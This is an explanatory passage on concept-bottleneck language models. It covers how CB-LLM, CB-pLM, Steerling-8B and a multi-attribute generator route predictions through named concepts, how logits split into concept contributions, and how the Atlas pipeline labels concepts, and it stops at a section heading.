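# Concept-bottleneck language models: explaining and steering generated text through named concepts

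## What a concept bottleneck is, and why generating text is harder than classifying it

A concept-bottleneck language model computes its predictions from a layer of units with readable names, such as "sports", "negative sentiment" or, in a model of proteins, "molecular weight". An ordinary language model also computes its predictions from a layer of numbers, but nobody chose what those numbers stand for. In a concept-bottleneck model, researchers choose the names in advance and train the units to match them. A reader can check which concepts raised the score of a particular word, and a user can change a concept's value and see how the text changes.

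The usual alternative is to train a model without named concepts and search it for concepts afterwards, for instance by fitting a small classifier, called a probe, to its internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). A concept layer sits in the path of the prediction, so the uncertainty is instead about how much of the prediction runs through the named units and how much goes around them.

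### From a context to a token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a context, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program repeatedly draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If it draws "all" first, the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

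Inside the model the calculation has two stages. A large neural network first turns the context into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has computed at that position. In Steerling-8B, the model that Madsen and colleagues built, the list has 4,096 entries. The output layer then holds one list of the same length for each token in the vocabulary, and it scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Writing *h* for the hidden state and *w*(*y*) for the list that belongs to token *y*:

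logit(*y*) = *h* · *w*(*y*)

The score is the token's logit. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results over the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. In the example, the logit for "all" is only 0.29 higher than the logit for "the".

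This arithmetic is why placing concepts close to the output is attractive. If the hidden state is a sum of pieces, one for each concept, then so is each logit, and we can read off how much "sports" contributed to the logit for "goal".

Training adjusts the model to give the actual next token in real text a higher probability. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average, which gives a more readable number. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and equals the vocabulary size for a model that spreads its probability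 evenly. That size is 100,281 for Steerling-8B and only 33 for CB-pLM, the protein model that Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues describe in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (2024).

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, call perplexity the standard intrinsic measure of a language model, meaning one that needs no particular application. The model under test scores text that people wrote and that it did not see in training. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, instead use a separate language model to score text generated by their model, CB-LLM. Perplexity then measures how fluent the output is according to that second model, and they report that it can rise to around 500 when a sentence becomes incoherent. The two kinds of perplexity measure different things, so their values are not comparable.

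### The original concept bottleneck

The name comes from image classification. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea by splitting a classifier into two parts. The first part, *g*, maps an input *x* to a short list of concept values, and the second, *f*, maps those values to the label, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The concepts are called a bottleneck because *f* has no direct access to the input, and all its information about the image has to pass through them.

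One of their two tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray. The concepts were ten features that radiologists already use, including bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. In a toy version with just those two concepts, each scored from 0 to 3, the grade is half their sum. The model looks at an x-ray, scores both features at 2 and predicts grade 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets that concept to 0. The grade falls to 1 without any retraining. The real model used a small neural network instead of the half-sum, but corrections work the same way.

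Training such a model takes examples that carry both the label and the concept values, and it uses two losses. A task loss measures the error in the final label, and a concept loss measures how far each unit is from the true value of its concept. In the joint form of training, the model minimises

task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where the number λ sets how much the concepts count. With a small λ, the units drift towards whatever helps the label most. Koh and colleagues saw the consequence in the x-ray task when they set λ to 0.01: replacing the model's concept values with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse. The names were still attached to the units, but the units no longer meant quite what the names said.

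With a better setting, the constraint reduced accuracy little, if at all. On the x-ray task, which grades severity from 0 to 3, the joint model's typical error (the root mean square) was 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the other task, which identifies 200 bird species through 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint model got 19.9% of birds wrong, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The x-ray model also predicted the concepts more accurately than a probe could recover them from the ordinary network, with an average error of about 0.53 against 0.68.

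Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues copied the corrections from the values recorded in the dataset rather than asking a radiologist to make them, so a doctor using the model might reduce the error less. When *f* was trained on true concept values instead of predicted ones, the model improved more when all ten concepts were corrected but did slightly worse when none were.

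### Why a list of concepts runs out

This design suits text classification about as well as image classification. Sun and colleagues built a classifier that used 248 concepts to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. It was 98.06% accurate, compared with 97.78% for an ordinary network they fine-tuned for the same task. A few hundred concepts seem to be plenty for choosing between two labels.

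The concepts used to classify a document are far too few to predict the next word. A classifier makes one prediction per document, while a generator makes one per token, so a 100-token passage takes 100 predictions, each of which depends on the tokens already chosen. Each prediction is also a choice among about 100,000 candidates in a vocabulary like Steerling's.

A more serious problem is that a short list of concepts leaves out information needed to predict the next token. If a generator's only route to the output is a layer of four news topics (world, sport, business and technology), any two contexts with the same four values must get exactly the same probabilities for the next token. "The match ended in a" and "The referee blew the" are both entirely about sport, so the model would give them the same probabilities, even though "draw" fits the first and "whistle" fits the second.

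More concepts would help with this pair, but the next pair would need still more. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate how many kinds of knowledge word prediction requires. A model needs arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is", a fact about Virginia Woolf to say who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and information about the relative strength of adjectives to finish "The room wasn't just big it was" with "enormous". It also needs grammar at every token. One could add a unit for each author and each rule of agreement, but every new unit would need labelled examples, and there would always be more units to add.

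Steerling-8B is the best test so far of how much a long list of concepts can capture. It has 33,732 named concepts, and Madsen and colleagues still gave it 101,196 units without names. They call the part of the hidden state that neither group reproduces the residual. In a trial on a smaller model of about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), they removed the residual and kept both groups of units. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of picking the likeliest continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Chance on that test is 0.25, so the small model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. This was one comparison at a modest size, but it supports the same conclusion as the argument from the two sports sentences.

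Generators therefore add unnamed units alongside the named concepts. These units are trained without labels and hold whatever else the prediction needs. Koh and colleagues had already raised the possibility of using such a side channel when the concept list is incomplete. They also noted that if the side channel can encode that a text is about sport, changing the "sport" unit no longer isolates that concept. They suggested training the channel to prevent this, and later builders of text generators have tried several ways of doing so.

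Researchers applied concept bottlenecks to generating images before text. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) uses the human face as its example. A dataset may label hair colour, eye colour and skin tone, but no practical set of labels settles every detail of a face, so Ismail and colleagues added one unlabelled channel to represent the rest. They trained with the generator's usual loss, a concept loss, and an orthogonality loss, which penalises overlap between the direction of the unlabelled channel's vector and those of the named concepts. They fitted the layer to three families of image generator, including diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. Kulkarni (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, counted theirs as the only earlier work to bring concept bottlenecks to image generation.

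Their results give a first idea of how much control remains when a model has an unnamed channel. They generated faces that lacked a given attribute, switched on the concept for that attribute, and used a separate classifier to check for it in the new image. Across 40 attributes, the attribute appeared in 23.1% of cases for one family of generators, compared with 2.9% and 1.2% for two conventional models from that family, which take the labels as an input. This is a large improvement, but switching on the concept still failed about three times in four.

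Sun and colleagues applied the same arrangement to ordinary text, and credit it to earlier image models. They explain that the named units alone cannot capture every concept needed to predict tokens, which fits the sports example.

### Filling in masks instead of writing left to right

The loop described above, in which a model adds one token at a time to the end of the text, is called autoregressive generation. CB-LLM and most other large language models work this way. Steerling-8B uses masked diffusion instead.

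In masked diffusion, each training step picks a noise level between 0 and 1 and, with that probability, replaces each token with a special mask symbol. At a level of 0.3, about three tokens in ten are masked. The network then predicts the masked tokens from the rest, and the loss is the same negative log-probability as before, averaged over the masked positions only. To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps. It can fill several at once, in any order. Each masked position has its own hidden state and its own logits, so everything above about scoring the next token also applies to scoring a masked token.

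Plain masked diffusion is slow because each newly filled token can change the hidden states at all the other positions, so the model has to recompute them at every step. Madsen and colleagues avoid most of this recomputation in their model, Steerling, by dividing the text into blocks of 64 tokens. Each position draws on every position in its own block and in earlier blocks, but not on later blocks. Steerling finishes a block and stores its results before starting the next, so it still writes the blocks from left to right.

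The team accepted the extra work of using diffusion for two reasons related to concepts. First, a concept such as "formal tone" usually spreads over a phrase, and a model that fills in many positions together can express it wherever it fits best. Second, the mask symbol gives the model a trained way to represent a missing word, which helps in measuring how much a word in the prompt mattered. The concept layer does not require diffusion, and the team also fitted it to autoregressive models in smaller experiments.

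### Four systems

Most of the evidence about concept bottlenecks in generated sequences comes from four systems, which differ widely in what they produce and how many named concepts they use.

CB-LLM (2024–25) starts from Llama-3-8B, an existing 8-billion-parameter language model, and adds a concept layer through further training. For generation, its named concepts are the categories of a labelled dataset, so there are very few: two for reviews (positive and negative), four for news topics and 14 in the largest case.

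CB-pLM (2024–25) generates proteins, whose "text" is a sequence of amino acids. Ismail and colleagues trained versions with 24 million to 3 billion parameters, using 718 concepts. Many of the concepts are biological annotations, and others are physical properties that software can calculate from the sequence. CB-pLM is also a masked model, and redesigns a protein by masking a small part of the sequence and filling it in again.

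Steerling-8B (2026), from the company Guide Labs, is the only one of the four trained from the start as a general-purpose language model with a concept layer. Guide Labs trained its 8 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens of text, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code.

*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) describes the newest model, a generator that controls several attributes at once. In the main experiments, it writes restaurant reviews with a specified sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense, and it represents each attribute by a vector of 32 numbers, whereas CB-LLM would use a single unit. Bing and Shao built it on existing language models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters and tested it on combinations of attributes that were not in its training data.

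## Where the concept layer sits in the language model

All four systems use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers that keeps one list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates each list using the lists at other positions. Steerling-8B has 32 layers. Each token's list after the last layer is its hidden state, which an ordinary model sends directly to the output layer.

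CB-LLM, CB-pLM and Steerling-8B insert their concepts at this last step. The model then uses only multiplication and addition to get from a concept to a token's logit, so we can calculate exactly how much the concept contributed. Bing and Shao instead feed their concepts into every layer of the generator. This lets the concepts affect more of the computation, but we can no longer split a logit into one contribution per concept.

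### CB-LLM: two layers side by side

Sun and colleagues take the hidden state that Llama-3-8B computes at a position and pass it to two layers in parallel. The concept layer has *k* units, one for each named concept, and outputs their activations *a*₁ to *a*ₖ. The other layer outputs the activations *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ of *u* unnamed units. CB-LLM joins the two lists end to end, and a linear output layer turns the combined list into one logit per token:

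logit(*y*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *W*(*i*, *y*) + Σ *v*ⱼ *V*(*j*, *y*)

Here *W*(*i*, *y*) is the learned weight between concept *i* and token *y*, and *V*(*j*, *y*) is the learned weight between unnamed unit *j* and token *y*. If "sport" has an activation of 4 and its weight for "goal" is 0.5, it adds 2 to the logit for "goal". The news model has four named concepts, so each token has four concept weights. A reader can sort the weights for "sport" across all tokens to see which words it promotes.

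The concept units apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Sun and colleagues chose it because a negative activation would be ambiguous. A value of −3 for "sport" could mean that the text is not about sport or that it is about something opposed to sport. With ReLU, an inactive concept has an activation of zero and adds nothing to any logit. An active concept can still make a token less likely, because its weights may be negative.

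CB-LLM recomputes the activations at every position. In one example, a review contains the words "zero complaints", and the sentiment reading is neutral at "zero" and becomes strongly positive at "complaints".

The output layer receives only these *k* + *u* activations, so any information the named concepts leave out must come through the unnamed units.

### CB-pLM: one set of concept values per protein

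The protein model computes a hidden state for each amino acid, and one more for a marker at the start of the sequence. This extra hidden state serves as a summary of the whole protein. Ismail and colleagues use it as follows:

1. A small network maps the summary to 718 concept values.
2. The model multiplies each value by that concept's embedding, a learned list of numbers, to get one vector per concept.
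3. At each masked position, another network turns the local hidden state into an unnamed vector. Training discourages this vector from overlapping with the concept vectors.
4. The model joins the concept vectors and the unnamed vector end to end, and a linear layer scores every possible amino acid for that position.

The concept values come from the summary, so they are the same at every position in the protein. If a high value for hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, adds 0.7 to the logit for the amino acid leucine, it adds 0.7 at every masked position. Only the unnamed vector can make leucine more likely at one position than at another. Using the same values everywhere suits properties of the whole protein, such as molecular weight. It would suit ordinary text less well, since a review may praise the food in one sentence and complain about the service in the next.

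Ismail and colleagues also read the weights of the linear layer to see which amino acids the model associates with a concept and whether two concepts have become entangled. If a concept's weights are all small, changing its value will barely affect the protein.

### Steerling-8B: the hidden state as a sum

Steerling-8B rewrites the hidden state as a sum of vectors, each with 4,096 entries, like the hidden state. Madsen and colleagues compute the sum in four steps.

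1. Two small networks read the hidden state *h*. One outputs an activation *k*ᵢ for each of the 33,732 named concepts, and the other outputs an activation *u*ⱼ for each of the 101,196 unnamed units. A sigmoid function squeezes every activation into the range from 0 to 1. The units do not compete, so "sport" and "formal tone" can both be close to 1.
2. Each unit has an embedding, written *K*ᵢ for a named concept and *U*ⱼ for an unnamed unit. Steerling multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results, which gives a named part *k̂* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ and an unnamed part *û* = Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ.
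3. The residual is whatever these two parts leave out: *ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*.
4. The output layer receives the sum *h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*.

Substituting the third line into the fourth gives *h̄* = *h*. When the finished model generates text without intervention, the output layer therefore receives the same hidden state as it would with no concept layer. This differs greatly from the original concept bottleneck, in which the final step received only the concept values. During training, however, the sum differs from *h* because Madsen and colleagues randomly delete part of the residual to make the model rely on it less.

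An earlier design from the same company passed only the named and unnamed parts to the output layer. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) wrote that "every prediction must go through concepts", which was true of that design if the unnamed units count as concepts. The claim is not strictly true of the model that Guide Labs released, where part of each prediction can go through the residual.

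Guide Labs' tests differ on how much the residual matters. The small trial model described above did clearly worse without it, but the release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it from the 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The documentation for the released software, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, also describes the residual as a small correction term.

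The tests differ because the small model was trained without a residual from the start, whereas the large one was trained with a residual that was removed only afterwards. The random deletions during training had also prepared the large model for this removal. Its results suggest that the finished model can do without most of the residual, but not that Guide Labs could have trained an equally good model without one.

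Storing a full embedding for each unnamed unit would take 101,196 × 4,096 numbers, or about 414 million. Madsen and colleagues instead store 256 numbers per unit, plus one shared table that converts each unit's 256 numbers into a vector with 4,096 entries. This takes about 27 million numbers, roughly 15 times fewer. In matrix form, *U* = *AB*, where *A* has 256 columns and *B* has 256 rows.

The compact form limits what the unnamed units can represent. Every unnamed embedding is a mixture of the same 256 vectors, so the unnamed part can vary in at most 256 independent directions, while the hidden state has 4,096. Anything outside those directions has to go into the named part or the residual. In a trial on the small model, the compact form left accuracy unchanged but lowered the concept layer's share of the logits from about 0.90 to 0.80. In another trial, increasing the unnamed units from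 three to five times the number of named concepts produced no measurable gain, perhaps partly because the extra units would have been mixtures of the same 256 vectors.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

The output layer multiplies *h̄* by the list *w*(*y*) that belongs to token *y*. Multiplying a sum by a list gives the same result as multiplying each piece separately and adding up, so:

logit(*y*) = Σ *k*ᵢ (*K*ᵢ · *w*(*y*)) + Σ *u*ⱼ (*U*ⱼ · *w*(*y*)) + *ε* · *w*(*y*)

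Each term in the first two sums is one unit's contribution, which is the unit's activation multiplied by a number that measures how strongly its embedding favours the token. This number is fixed after training, so only the activation has to be computed for each new text.

In this example with invented numbers, the context is "The match ended in a" and the candidate is "draw". "Sport" has an activation of 0.8, and its embedding multiplied by the list for "draw" gives 2.5, so it contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. "Football" has an activation of 0.5 and a product of 1.0, so it contributes 0.5. The unnamed units contribute 1.2 in total and the residual contributes 0.3, so the logit is 4.0. The table also shows the same calculation for "whistle".

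| Source of the contribution | "draw" | "whistle" |
|---|---|---|
| "sport" | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| "football" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| unnamed units | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| residual | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| **logit** | **4.0** | **1.8** |

"Sport" supplies half of the logit for "draw", but it raises the logit for "whistle" by just as much, so it does not affect which of the two words the model prefers. "Draw" is about nine times as likely as "whistle" because its logit is 2.2 higher, and that gap comes entirely from the unnamed units and the residual. The named concepts explain only why both words are more likely than, say, "parliament".

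CB-LLM and CB-pLM allow the same kind of split, without a residual term, because joining lists end to end and applying one linear layer also produces a sum with a separate term for each concept. CB-LLM learns a separate weight for every pair of concept and token, which requires relatively few weights when there are only a handful of concepts. With Steerling's 33,732 named concepts and 100,281 tokens, it would take about 3.4 billion weights. Storing an embedding for each concept instead takes only 138 million numbers, because all the concepts share one output layer.

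Madsen and colleagues rightly call Steerling's split exact, since it involves no approximation. But it would be just as exact with random vectors in place of all the embeddings, because the residual would change to make up the difference and the terms would still add up to 4.0. This sum is therefore no evidence that the unit called "sport" has anything to do with sport. Whether it does depends on the labels and on how closely training made the unit follow them.

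We can also use the split to predict what happens when we edit a concept. If we set "sport" to zero and change nothing else, the logit for "draw" falls from 4.0 to 2.0. In Steerling this works only if the residual keeps its old value. If a program recalculated *ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û* after the edit, the residual would grow by exactly what we had removed, and the logit would return to 4.0.

### Keeping the list of contributions short

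A sigmoid's output gets close to zero but never reaches it, so without a further step, each of Steerling's 134,928 units would add something to every logit, and an explanation would have too many terms to read. Madsen and colleagues therefore limited the model to its top 32 named concepts and top 128 unnamed units at each position during mid-training, the second stage of training. Each logit then has contributions from at most 160 units, plus the residual.

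The residual is the hidden state minus the parts that the model keeps, so it includes the contributions of any units that the limit leaves out. If the top 128 unnamed units account for only 0.9 of the 1.2 in the example, the list becomes much shorter, but the residual rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The limit makes an explanation more useful only if training also concentrates the information in a few units. To encourage this, Madsen and colleagues raised the rate of random deletion in the residual from 0.1 to 0.3 at the same stage.

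CB-LLM has few named concepts, so Sun and colleagues limit the connections from concepts to tokens rather than the number of active concepts. They add an elastic-net penalty, which discourages large weights and drives many of the weaker ones to exactly zero. For example, "sport" might keep its link to "goal" and lose an accidental link to "the". The penalty applies only to the weights of the named concepts, so the unnamed units can still affect any token.

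Steerling has no comparable limit on connections. An active concept's embedding has a nonzero dot product with nearly every token's vector. Each active concept therefore shifts almost all of the 100,281 logits at least slightly, even though a reader sees only a short list of concepts for each token.

### A concept code that enters every layer

Bing and Shao's model has a separate encoder that produces the concept values and a generator that writes the text. During training, the encoder processes a restaurant review with a frozen language model (one whose parameters do not change). It averages the resulting hidden states and passes the average through four small networks, one for each attribute. It then joins their outputs into a concept code of 128 numbers.

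A classifier for each attribute has to predict the right label from that attribute's 32 numbers. This ties the numbers as a group to a name, but the individual numbers have no names, so a reader can tell that a code stands for "positive" but not what its seventh entry means.

The generator is another frozen transformer, to which Bing and Shao add a small number of trainable parameters. A component called the injector converts the code *z* into two lists for every layer *ℓ*, a scale *s* and a shift *b*, and changes the hidden values *h* at that layer entry by entry:

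new *h*ℓ = (1 + *s*ℓ(*z*)) × *h*ℓ + *b*ℓ(*z*)

With a scale of 0.1 and a shift of −0.3, a hidden value of 2.0 becomes (1 + 0.1) × 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.9. The scale and shift both start training at zero, so at first the generator behaves as if the injector were absent. This scale-and-shift version was unstable on one of the language models, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, so there the injector only adds a vector to the hidden values, through a gate that starts at about 5% of full strength.

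Suppose we switch the sentiment part of the code from positive to negative. This changes the values at the first layer. Each later layer computes with the changed values from the layer before it and also receives a change of its own. Because the layers are nonlinear, the effects of sentiment and tense on a logit do not simply add up. We can run the model with both codes and compare the logits, but the difference depends on the other attributes and on the text so far, so we cannot make a table like the one for "draw" and "whistle".

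Within the code, each classifier takes only its own 32 numbers as input, so replacing the sentiment numbers cannot change the predicted tense. Bing and Shao originally added a training loss to enforce this separation, but dropped it because it was always zero. Replacing the sentiment numbers may still change the tense of the generated text, because the generator receives all four groups of numbers.

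The code is also only a partial bottleneck, because the generator processes the text written so far through its own layers and the code only adjusts what those layers compute. This design needs no unnamed units because grammar, facts and everything else without a name pass through the transformer itself. When the model writes a new review, the encoder has no finished text to process, so the user needs another way to obtain a code.

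A concept code that enters at every layer gives more control over the text, because it can affect how the early layers process the whole context. A concept that acts only just before the output can raise the logit for "was", but the earlier layers will not take the past tense into account until the word is in the text. Madsen and colleagues combine the two approaches in Steerling. They use the last step before the output for explanations, but to steer the text they also add a concept's embedding to the hidden state at earlier layers.

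### The transformer below the concepts

None of these designs makes the transformer itself readable. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer holds only about 4% of the parameters, and the 32 layers beneath it work much like those of any other language model.

Given the prompt "The square root of 4 is", a concept such as "arithmetic" might contribute strongly to the logit for "2", but it would probably raise the logits for "3" and "5" as well. The information that singles out "2" has to be in the hidden state before it reaches the concept layer. The contributions can show that this information reached the output through unnamed units, but not how the transformer computed the answer.

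The exact calculation also starts from the activations, so it shows what follows from an activation of 0.8 for "sport" but not why it is 0.8. In their post on the earlier design, Ismail and colleagues trace an activation back to the prompt with integrated gradients. This method gradually changes a prompt token's embedding from that of the mask symbol to that of the actual word and adds up the effect on the activation. The result is a score for each word's influence, but it does not show the steps between the word and the activation.

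A sceptical forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, compares the design to placing a sparse autoencoder before the output layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few learned directions. The post raises the worry that the model could look interpretable while its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

The concepts affect the output at the last step, where removing a contribution of 2.0 lowers the logit by 2.0 if the other parts stay fixed. The concern is more serious for the layers below, which could determine the token "draw" just as an ordinary model would, leaving the concept layer only to divide that result into parts. Steerling's architecture doesn't rule this out, because *h̄* equals *h*. CB-LLM and CB-pLM have no residual, but their transformers could also determine a token first and pass the result to the output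 through the unnamed part.

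## Where the concept labels come from

A unit gets its meaning from the texts that carry its label during training, so its name can only be as accurate as the labelling. If someone swapped the labels "sport" and "business" throughout the training data of a news generator, the model would train just as well, but the unit called "sport" would respond to business news.

Labels are expensive, which limits how many concepts a model can have. Researchers have taken labels from the classes of existing datasets, known properties of proteins, and other language models.

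### Classes from existing datasets

CB-LLM's named concepts are the categories of four public datasets. Sun and colleagues used SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and Yelp for sentiment, AG News for four news topics, and DBpedia for 14 types of encyclopedia entry. They also built a chatbot with four concepts, two for whether the user's request is benign or harmful and two for whether the reply is benign or toxic. Bing and Shao's generator similarly depends on reviews already labeled for each attribute.

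Dataset classes make it easy to check whether the units work. The most active unit matched the class of the text in 94% of cases on AG News and 99% on DBpedia, both within one percentage point of an ordinary Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to classify the same texts. But a class describes a whole text, so a complaint about parking counts as positive if the review is positive overall. The classes are also broad. The news model has a unit for sport but none for football.

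Sun and colleagues suggest that a generator could use a larger concept vocabulary without hand-made labels, but they tested their method only on classifiers. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. They then used a sentence-embedding model to turn each concept phrase and training text into a vector that reflects its meaning. The label for each text and concept was the dot product of their vectors. Scoring the largest datasets this way took about 1.6 hours, whereas a language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

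The raw scores were too noisy to match an ordinary classifier. On Yelp, the classifier trained on them was 93.1% accurate, and it reached the 98.06% reported earlier only after a correction. The correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a class other than the text's. This makes class labels necessary again and introduces new errors. If a negative review praises the food, its score for "amazing flavors" becomes zero, which trains the unit to ignore praise in negative reviews.

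The damage seems to have been limited. One review in the paper praises the lobster tails but complains about the price, and the classifier rated it negative. When the researchers disabled the "overpriced" unit, the "amazing flavors" unit was active enough to help make the prediction positive. Crowd workers also compared the names of units with the texts that activated them most, and rated the match 4.12 out of 5 on average. These results are encouraging, but a generator would be a harder test because it would have to apply the concepts at every token.

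### Known properties of proteins

Ismail and colleagues gave CB-pLM 718 concepts, using protein properties that biologists had already catalogued. They took 704 from annotations in the SWISS-PROT database, leaving out rare ones. These cover 162 cellular components, 159 protein clusters, 140 biological processes, 106 molecular functions, 101 taxonomic groups and 36 organisms.

A program called Biopython calculated the other 14 directly from the amino-acid sequence, so nobody had to judge whether those labels fit. They include molecular weight, electric charge and aromaticity, which is the proportion of amino acids that are phenylalanine, tryptophan or tyrosine. A protein with 12 of these among its 150 amino acids has an aromaticity of 0.08.

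Ismail and colleagues tested control on these 14 concepts because the same program can measure them in a newly generated protein. The other 704 are much harder to test because a new protein has no database entry.

Many proteins lack values for most of the concepts. The team left the missing values out of the concept loss, so training did not treat an unknown property as an absent one.

Even correct labels can produce a useless unit if they are badly scaled. CB-pLM's training scales all numerical labels from 0 to 1. When the team deliberately changed the scaling for aromaticity in one experiment, the unit's weights to the amino acids ended up close to zero, and changing its value no longer controlled the protein. This failure was visible in the weights before anyone tried to use the unit.

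Ismail and colleagues list the need for annotated training data among the main limitations of their approach. The problem is worse for ordinary text, because no program can score a sentence for sarcasm the way Biopython calculates molecular weight.

### Atlas: a vocabulary built by language models

Steerling needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of general text. To produce them, Madsen and colleagues built Atlas, a pipeline in which one language model tags a sample of the text, a clustering program groups the tags into concepts, and a smaller model labels the rest of the text with those concepts. They chose this over an existing dictionary of 40,000 common words because a single word cannot name an idea like "ranked-choice ballot counting".

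The sample had 6.6 million documents: web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Atlas split them into 44 million chunks, joining consecutive sentences until each chunk reached about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1, an openly available model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk under headings such as topic, purpose and tone. The tags for a passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game included "video-games", "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "technical".

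This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Many were synonyms or far too specific. Madsen and colleagues accepted this because a later step can merge duplicates but cannot recover an idea that was never tagged.

To turn the tags into concepts, they proceeded as follows:

1. A sentence-embedding model, the same one that Sun and colleagues used, turned each distinct tag into a vector. A clustering algorithm grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell together.
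2. Mistral scored how well the tags in each cluster belonged together. The team discarded about 17,000 clusters with low scores.
3. Mistral gave each remaining cluster a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description.
4. The team merged concepts with very similar names and descriptions, in several passes, until about 33,606 remained.

They also wrote shorter lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. Together with the clustered concepts, these make up Steerling's 33,732 named concepts.

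The vocabulary is much more detailed for technical subjects than for everyday ones. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and analysis, geometry and algebra alone have more than 3,700. Madsen and colleagues say that this reflects the pretraining text, but their sampling probably explains much of the emphasis on mathematics. They balanced the sample across kinds of document, although about 84% of the pretraining text was web pages and rewritten versions of them.

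In the last stage, they trained a model with about 0.6 billion parameters to assign concepts to new text. The model compares a vector for each chunk of text with a learned vector for each clustered concept. This is much like Sun and colleagues' scoring method, except that training adjusts the vectors. They trained the model on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks, chosen to include more examples of rare concepts, and then used it to label about 11 billion chunks.

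Each label applies to a whole chunk. If a passage about a football club's debts is labeled "football" and "corporate debt", the labels don't show which words belong to which concept. The model has to learn this during training, although the team later made a small set of token-level labels for steering.

The labels are also positive-only, meaning that they list only the concepts the labelling model detected in a chunk. An unlisted concept may be absent from the chunk, or the model may have missed it.

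### How good the labels are

Madsen and colleagues used Mistral again to rate how relevant the labels were to their chunks, on a scale from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50. The labelling model's predictions averaged only 2.94 on chunks it had not seen in training. The team counts a score of 2 as a success, even though it means a weak or tangential connection, so the high success rates they report (97.5% for the tags) are less impressive than they sound.

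The lowest average matters most because it is for the labelling model's predictions, which Steerling learned from. It may be lower partly because the lists of labels were longer. Mistral rated about eight predicted concepts per chunk, compared with about four derived from the original tags.

Mistral had also written the tags, named the clusters and judged which clusters to keep, so it could easily miss its own mistakes. People who rated the tags and concepts for a sample of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. This suggests that Mistral's scores were not too high, but the sample was small, and the reported scores for the labelling model's predictions come from Mistral alone.

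A separate human study tested whether the concept names made sense. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with its label. They ranked the words by lift, a word's frequency in those chunks divided by its frequency in all chunks. If "nectar" made up 0.2% of the words in chunks labelled "beekeeping" and 0.001% of the words overall, its lift would be 200.

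In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts from across subject areas. They named each list and rated how clearly its words pointed to one recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52 out of 5. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 and 17% were 1 or 2, meaning the person found the words incoherent or noisy.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

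| Source of the name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The wrong names scored much lower, so the raters were not just approving anything plausible. When they compared an Atlas name with a human one for the same list, they preferred the Atlas name with a probability of 0.62. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because Mistral had chosen its names from 50 to 100 tags per cluster, while the people had only the word lists.

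The study gives good evidence that Mistral can name a group of texts sensibly. But it covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand, and the raters never saw the texts. A name can fit a concept's typical words well even if many individual chunks are mislabeled.

### What label errors do to a unit

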